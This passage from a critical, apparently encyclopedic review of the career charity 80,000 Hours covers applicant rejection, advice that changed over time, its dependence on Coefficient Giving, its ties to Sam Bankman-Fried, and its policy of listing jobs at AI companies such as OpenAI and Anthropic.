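The most encouraging accounts tend to come from people who eventually succeeded. In 80,000 Hours' *How to cope with rejection in your career* (2023), one of its podcast hosts recalls applying to ten doctoral programmes and getting into one, then failing to get jobs at several charities and dropping out of one hiring round for fear of another rejection. *Applying to EA orgs* recounts applying to 16 organisations, and spending more than 100 hours, before getting a job as a recruiter at one of them. Both accounts show that persistence can work, but people who persisted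 without success have less reason to write about it and are less likely to be hired to write advice.

### How common is the harm?

The fullest account of the harm is *The Cost of Rejection* (2021), by a therapist who works with members of the effective altruism movement and writes as Daystar Eld. It argues that a refusal hurts more when it comes from people the applicant admires and when there are few similar employers. Many of the therapist's clients worried about whether they were doing enough good. A few organisations told Daystar Eld that they received between about 47 and 124 applications for a post. The essay says that "a number of people" had burnt out of the movement, or felt unable to continue in it, because they felt inadequate.

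A therapist is well placed to see this kind of distress, but mostly sees people who are struggling and so cannot tell how many others recover easily from a rejection. The essay is also about effective altruist employers in general and gives no figure for how many of the clients had followed advice from 80,000 Hours. Rejection is also different from burnout, which usually means exhaustion from prolonged stress at work and can affect people who got the jobs they wanted. Some rejected applicants are miserable for a month and then find something better. To measure the effect of rejection, a survey would need to follow successful and unsuccessful applicants of similar ability and compare them a year or two later. 80,000 Hours could do this with people who applied for its advising, particularly those who narrowly qualified or narrowly missed out.

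Daystar Eld expected the number of disappointed people to grow with the movement. A commenter on *The Cost of Rejection* replied that jobs at effective altruist organisations and the number of committed members had both grown by about 20% a year since 2015. Both could be right. If the movement started with 1,000 members and 200 jobs, and both grew by 20% a year, it would have about 2,490 members and 500 jobs after five years. One member in five would still have a job, but the number without one would have risen from 800 to about 1,990.

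80,000 Hours has disputed the more sweeping claims. When a commenter wrote that "a huge fraction" of newcomers came away demoralised, a staff member replied that there was too little evidence for this, and that many people had told the organisation it made them more motivated. The reply is fair, although grateful people are probably more likely to write in than people who have given up.

Better information about the odds of getting a job would help applicants, whatever those odds are. Daystar Eld asked employers to state openly how competitive each post was. Another commenter said they had suggested to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the organisation publish figures for the employers on its job board. By the commenter's account, the only one available, Wiblin responded by asking whether they had tried contacting the employers directly. The suggestion was a good one, because 80,000 Hours could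 collect the figures once for thousands of readers who would otherwise each have to ask. Some would then apply for fewer jobs or start looking elsewhere sooner.

### When the advice changes

Even people who follow the advice successfully can find that it has changed by the time they finish training. One commenter on Daystar Eld's essay imagined a reader called Sally, who discovers 80,000 Hours, chooses a career and goes to graduate school for it. When she finishes, only two organisations in her area are hiring, and they may no longer think her degree is useful. The commenter based Sally on people they knew, though none matched her exactly.

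Real changes in the advice have been nearly as awkward. In its early years, 80,000 Hours recommended management consulting and technology start-ups as ways to build career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that help a person do more good later. It told readers of its career guide to build broad, flexible skills because nobody could predict which problems would matter most by the time they reached their forties. In its 2017 annual report, it instead recommended narrower skills that applied directly to the most pressing problems. Depending on whether they read the guide or the report, a graduate might have gone into consulting or started a doctorate in machine learning.

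The old page stayed up without a warning until a critic on the EA Forum complained. Staff then apologised and added a note. 80,000 Hours listed its failure to update its writing on career capital among its mistakes of 2018, and the second edition of its guide, in 2023, substantially changed the recommendations. 80,000 Hours was right to change its mind if the evidence had changed. But leaving contradictory advice online is harder to excuse, because a reader could make a decision lasting several years based on a page staff no longer believed.

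A defender of 80,000 Hours told the same critic that most of its advice would stay close to the best available even if the ranking changed. If AI policy filled up, for example, a person trained for it could move to other technology policy, and the crowding would be good news because more people would be working on the problem. The critic replied that someone might spend five or ten years preparing for operations work (running an organisation's finances, hiring and offices), find the field overcrowded, and be left with jobs that did little good and paid less than the career they had given up.

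The defender's argument mainly concerned whether the advice does good overall. The critic asked what 80,000 Hours owes each person who trusts it, and thought it should try not to leave any of them worse off, even if the gains to the world were larger. Staff replied that they took this responsibility seriously but did not expect to agree with the critic on the details. Their suggestions for a last-resort plan had included moving back in with parents and returning to the deli where the person worked last summer. The critic pointed out that this only works for people whose parents can take them in and whose old employer would rehire them.

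In AI safety, the standard for getting hired has risen more than the advice has changed. By 2023 the advisers were warning that jobs at research labs had become very competitive. They were still comfortable recommending the path, because people who learn machine learning can also use it to advise policymakers, move into information security or earn to give. This reasoning is convincing for a good engineer but less so for someone who has mainly run student groups and completed short fellowships, since employers outside the movement may not know how to judge that experience. The value of technical skills may also change. When 80,000 Hours announced a new edition of its career guide for 2026, its planned revisions included its advice on which skills to build as AI advances.

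## Is its advice independent of its donors and of AI companies?

Critics of 80,000 Hours point to its ties to the grantmaker that supplies most of its money, to a donor it held up as a model until prosecutors charged him with fraud, and to the AI companies whose vacancies it advertises. Each tie could create a conflict of interest by giving 80,000 Hours a reason to offer advice that suits someone other than the reader, who may spend years following it. A conflict of interest alone doesn't show that the advice was biased. Critics would also need a case in which 80,000 Hours recommended something different because of the tie.

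### One donor and most of the money

By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations. Its *Our donors* page lists only Coefficient Giving in the "over £20 million" bracket, and no other donor listed gave more than £2 million. Coefficient Giving's share is therefore at least 44%, and probably well above that, because the bracket has no upper limit. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it listed 13 grants from 2017 to 2025, totaling about $39.4 million. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about £30 million, or two-thirds of all donations.

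The table compares these grants with the yearly income in 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts*.

| Year | Grants listed ($M) | Income ($M) | Grants as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.13 | 2.03 | 55% |
| 2018 | 0.51 | 1.63 | 31% |
| 2019 | 4.80 | 7.18 | 67% |
| 2020 | 3.46 | 5.21 | 66% |
| 2021 | 0 | 1.21 | 0% |
| 2022 | 4.25 | 4.72 | 90% |
| 2023 | 15.92 | 17.80 | 89% |
| 2024 | 6.60 | 12.74 | 52% |

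A single year's share, such as the 89% for 2023, can mislead because money may reach the accounts in a different year from the one on the grant. The 2019 grant covered two years, according to *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* (2019), a page from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Two of the five grants from 2023 date from October and may have paid for work in 2024. Adding up all eight years removes most of this problem and gives a share of about 70%.

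At first, Open Philanthropy limited how much 80,000 Hours could depend on it. When it announced its first grant in 2017, it said it expected its 2018 grant to be the smallest of three sums: $1.25 million, the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, or enough to bring the charity's bank balance to $3.75 million. Open Philanthropy later explained that the amount from other donors was the smallest, so it gave $510,000 in 2018, though it had expected to give at least $750,000. This rule matched other donations dollar for dollar up to a limit, which gave 80,000 Hours a good reason to keep its other supporters. By 2023, however, Open Philanthropy's grants for the year were more than eight times the rest of the charity's income.

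The same funder also supports many of the organisations where 80,000 Hours' readers might work. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) found that Open Philanthropy gave about 71% of the money spent from 2021 to 2023 on building the effective altruism movement, which included work such as training people and choosing between causes. Together with two other funders, one of which it also supported heavily, it gave 82%. CEARCH interviewed staff and donors across the movement and reported a growing worry that this dominance made organisations less accountable. An adviser that fell out with Coefficient Giving would have few other funders to turn to, as would many of the employers it recommends.

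Jacob Davis criticizes the effective altruism movement from outside in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). He reports that in 2025 Coefficient Giving put nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in grants into long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million into global health and development. He thinks the movement now cares less about its founding principles than about building "a playground and safety net" for a privileged few. The article does not name 80,000 Hours when presenting these figures, which are about grants rather than career advice.

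A funder who sincerely feared AI would spend money in much the same way, so Davis also has to show that the work does little good. Part of that argument is weak. Davis cites Anthropic's valuation of around $1.5 trillion as a sign that AI safety no longer lacks money, but the money investors pay for shares in Anthropic doesn't fund policy institutes or independent researchers.

80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016, and the first grant on the list dates from 2017. That order gives some support to the defence that the adviser and the funder reached the same view separately. It doesn't settle the matter, because Open Philanthropy staff had followed 80,000 Hours for several years and were already making forecasts about the grant in December 2016. Even if the grants didn't produce the ranking, they could make it harder to abandon. The funder now lists all 13 under building capacity to deal with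 global catastrophic risks. If 80,000 Hours decided that malaria mattered more than AI, the team behind those grants would have much less reason to renew them.

The advice may also have partly caused the dependence. A commenter on CEARCH's findings, who with a spouse had been among 80,000 Hours' largest donors from 2014 to 2018, no longer considered giving to it. The couple had friends who had left promising careers because they were told they would do more good in AI safety, and the commenter disagreed about AI's priority. If donors who disagree stop giving, the organisation could be left with a single like-minded funder even if no one asked it to change its advice. The commenter expected that staff who lost faith in the focus on AI would probably leave too, and that the organisation would carry on as before. A member of staff, replying in a personal capacity, called it "a good question"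 whether 80,000 Hours was set up to make a change as large as moving away from that focus.

Most known cases of Open Philanthropy pressing 80,000 Hours, which it funds, concern the organization's claims about itself. In 2017 Open Philanthropy called some of 80,000 Hours' documents "salesy" and thought they gave the organization too much credit. In 2019 an Open Philanthropy analyst found that 80,000 Hours had overstated its influence. Open Philanthropy also planned to ask whether 80,000 Hours had produced written material that Open Philanthropy considered "high-quality and useful". Such a question gives a donor some influence over content, but there is no published example of staff changing a recommendation in response.

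One modest test of donor influence is the job board's decision in July 2026 to stop listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It kept junior roles because they can build useful skills. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager attributes the decision to faster AI progress than expected, and says that about 88% of users since the 2025 change of strategy had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to advanced AI. The manager doesn't mention donors, though an organisation influenced by its funder might not mention it either. But the change doesn't obviously serve Coefficient Giving, which still spends heavily on global health and gains nothing when charities in that field find it harder to hire. The manager more likely made the change for the reasons given.

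### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Before the collapse, 80,000 Hours' website presented him as a positive example of earning to give, and he was a guest on its podcast.

| Donor | Total given | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | £100,000 to £400,000 | Before 2017 |
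| Alameda Research, his trading firm | £50,000 to £100,000 | 2018 and 2019 |

These gifts total at most about 1% of all the money 80,000 Hours had received by 2026. They mattered more when he made them, because the organisation's income from 2012 to 2016 was only about $1.5 million. Even the bottom of his bracket, then worth around $150,000, would have been about a tenth of that. He was an important early donor, but 80,000 Hours probably gained more from him as an example. He seemed to prove that earning to give could produce a billionaire who wanted to give the money away, which gave staff a reason not to examine him too closely.

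One commenter on the EA Forum objected that 80,000 Hours had promoted Bankman-Fried "with untrue information". Its podcast interview with him had repeated the story that he drove a Corolla and slept on a beanbag, and the commenter thought some senior people in the movement probably knew this picture of frugality was false. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that there had been no intention to mislead. He said he had believed the press coverage, that Bankman-Fried hadn't contradicted it, and that he couldn't recall anyone else getting in touch afterwards to correct it. Bankman-Fried did mention in the interview that he liked "nice apartments". Wiblin apologised for any false impression.

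Other commenters asked what warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried the leaders of 80,000 Hours had heard in 2018. They said that some 80,000 Hours staff had worked at Alameda in its early days and had left with a low opinion of him. The reply was that the team was still discussing this and hoped to say more later. The questions concerned his conduct at Alameda, and nobody in the exchange produced evidence that anyone at 80,000 Hours knew of the fraud. One of the people asking said that even leaders who had heard the warnings could not have been expected to foresee a fraud on that scale.

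80,000 Hours called featuring Sam Bankman-Fried so prominently "a mistake we deeply regret". It removed most references to him but kept his old profile and podcast page as a public record, with notes about FTX's collapse. Ben Todd, by then the organisation's president, wrote in 2023 that he thought wanting the effective altruism movement to be "winning" had biased his judgement. He concluded that people should look harder at an ally who seems to be doing unusually well. He also suggested that the movement's organisations might refuse money from donors without proper governance, and said he would be slower to associate with people in controversial industries.

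Staff then revised the advice, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the changes. In the article on earning to give, they used Bankman-Fried as a warning and expressed more scepticism about plans to get extremely rich. In other articles, they put more weight on character and on limiting the harm a plan could do before pursuing its benefits. They also told readers not to do things that seem clearly wrong by ordinary standards for the sake of a greater good. They toned down language about doing "the most good", encouraged people slightly less to get involved in effective altruism, and began checking the people they profiled more carefully.

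Donors' money directly affected the advice in one of these changes. 80,000 Hours moved founding new projects out of its top group of careers, partly because less money was available to fund them after FTX collapsed. That was sensible, since a founder who can't raise money can't do much good. But it means a career's ranking can depend on how much money a few rich people have, even when nobody is trying to influence the advice.

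On 1 April 2025, 80,000 Hours separated from its legal parents, the Effective Ventures group of charities. It no longer answers to an organisation that also housed other effective altruist projects, which should make it clearer who is responsible for its decisions. The separation did not reduce its dependence on its main donor, which gave again in 2025 and 2026.

### Jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours warns that AI companies may be building something catastrophic, but it also helps people get jobs at them. Its reasoning is that if the companies are going to build powerful systems anyway, somebody inside them has to test the systems and protect them from theft. Critics answer that talented recruits also help the companies move faster and look responsible.

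No company is known to have paid for this help. 80,000 Hours says it has never accepted a corporate donation in exchange for promotion, though the start-up investor Y Combinator once gave it $50,000 to take part in a training programme. The ties to AI companies are mostly personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is widely seen as a key figure in early effective altruism, although he now denies any link.

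Many users misunderstood the job board even before the argument about AI companies peaked. It listed some jobs mainly to help people build skills, but these users assumed that every job on it did a lot of good. In a 2023 Forum poll with 140 votes, 55% chose the answer that they hadn't known this and thought it was important. People who disliked the policy were probably more likely to vote, but the misunderstanding was evidently common. The critic who ran the poll later said that changes to the board had mostly resolved the complaint.

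In 2023 another critic wrote privately to 80,000 Hours staff about job listings at OpenAI and Anthropic that seemed to have little to do with safety, including ones for an IT support engineer, a product manager and a "prompt engineer and librarian". Staff removed one listing. When the critic made the criticism public, 80,000 Hours replied that the best career step for some readers could be a job at one of these companies, "even in non-safety roles".

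By the summer of 2024 that position was harder to defend. Several safety researchers had left OpenAI, and the public had learned that departing staff risked losing their equity if they criticised the company. In July, Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless, and of failing to prioritise work on existential safety. Raemon would have preferred to remove Anthropic too, but thought the case for doing so was less clear.

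The manager of the job board agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and had lost confidence in its commitment to safety. But the manager said the board did not endorse organisations and, since the news broke, had listed only information security and direct safety roles at OpenAI. Even a reckless company should keep its models from leaking to competitors, so a security engineer there could still do good. The listings also linked to an article about the risks of working at an AI company.

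Commenters disagreed about what a safety researcher at OpenAI would accomplish. One estimated about a 55% chance that a "safety" role there had much to do with existential risk, and about a 25% chance that it did more good than harm. Another argued that pressure from colleagues would slowly pull researchers towards work that improved products. Defenders pointed out that OpenAI's safety teams had published real research that other companies could use even if OpenAI ignored it, and one of the harshest critics partly accepted this.

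The same critic asked who would need 80,000 Hours to tell them that OpenAI was hiring, since anyone able to make a difference there would surely have heard of it already. This is a good objection to advertising the company, but a weaker one to advertising a particular vacancy, which even a well-informed researcher might miss. The critics had a stronger point about appearances. A job board that describes its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems will look like it is recommending them, whatever its staff intend, and a link to a long article does little for a reader who goes straight to the application.

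80,000 Hours now has a clearer policy, telling users that listing a job "means we endorse the role, not the organisation". This is a stronger promise than the manager made in 2024, because 80,000 Hours is taking responsibility for each job it lists. Staff have also said that they don't list jobs at the leading AI companies if the work mainly advances what AI can do. But if they expected someone from their own audience to do better, they might list a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse. This is risky because anyone can use the job board.

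The written advice has also become more cautious. 80,000 Hours first published *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* in June 2023. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) posted a new version on the EA Forum, explaining that events over the following year had made them more concerned about such jobs. The article's recommendation is now "it's complicated". It says that some of these jobs may be the best thing readers could do and others may be extremely harmful, so readers should be willing to leave. Replying to the former donor, a staff member wrote, "I personally worry about this one a lot". 80,000 Hours cut the companies' listings and sharpened its warnings, which an adviser working for them would have been unlikely to do, but it did so only after bad news about OpenAI and sustained complaints.

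Williams (2026) argues more broadly, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, that effective altruists are now too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI take over from people. The criticism is aimed at the movement, but one version of it applies to 80,000 Hours. An organisation whose readers, friends and former clients work at AI companies may find it hard to conclude that nobody should work there. Its staff have considered that view and reported that some experts hold it, but they still list jobs at these companies.

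Donations from AI company employees could make this tie harder to judge. As Anthropic goes public, many of its employees are becoming rich, and some of them care about effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' statement about corporate donations doesn't cover gifts from a company's staff. The charity's donor list includes anonymous donors in every bracket below Coefficient Giving's, one of whom gave between £1 million and £2 million. Outsiders can't check whether any of these anonymous donors works for an AI company, but 80,000 Hours could disclose this without naming them.
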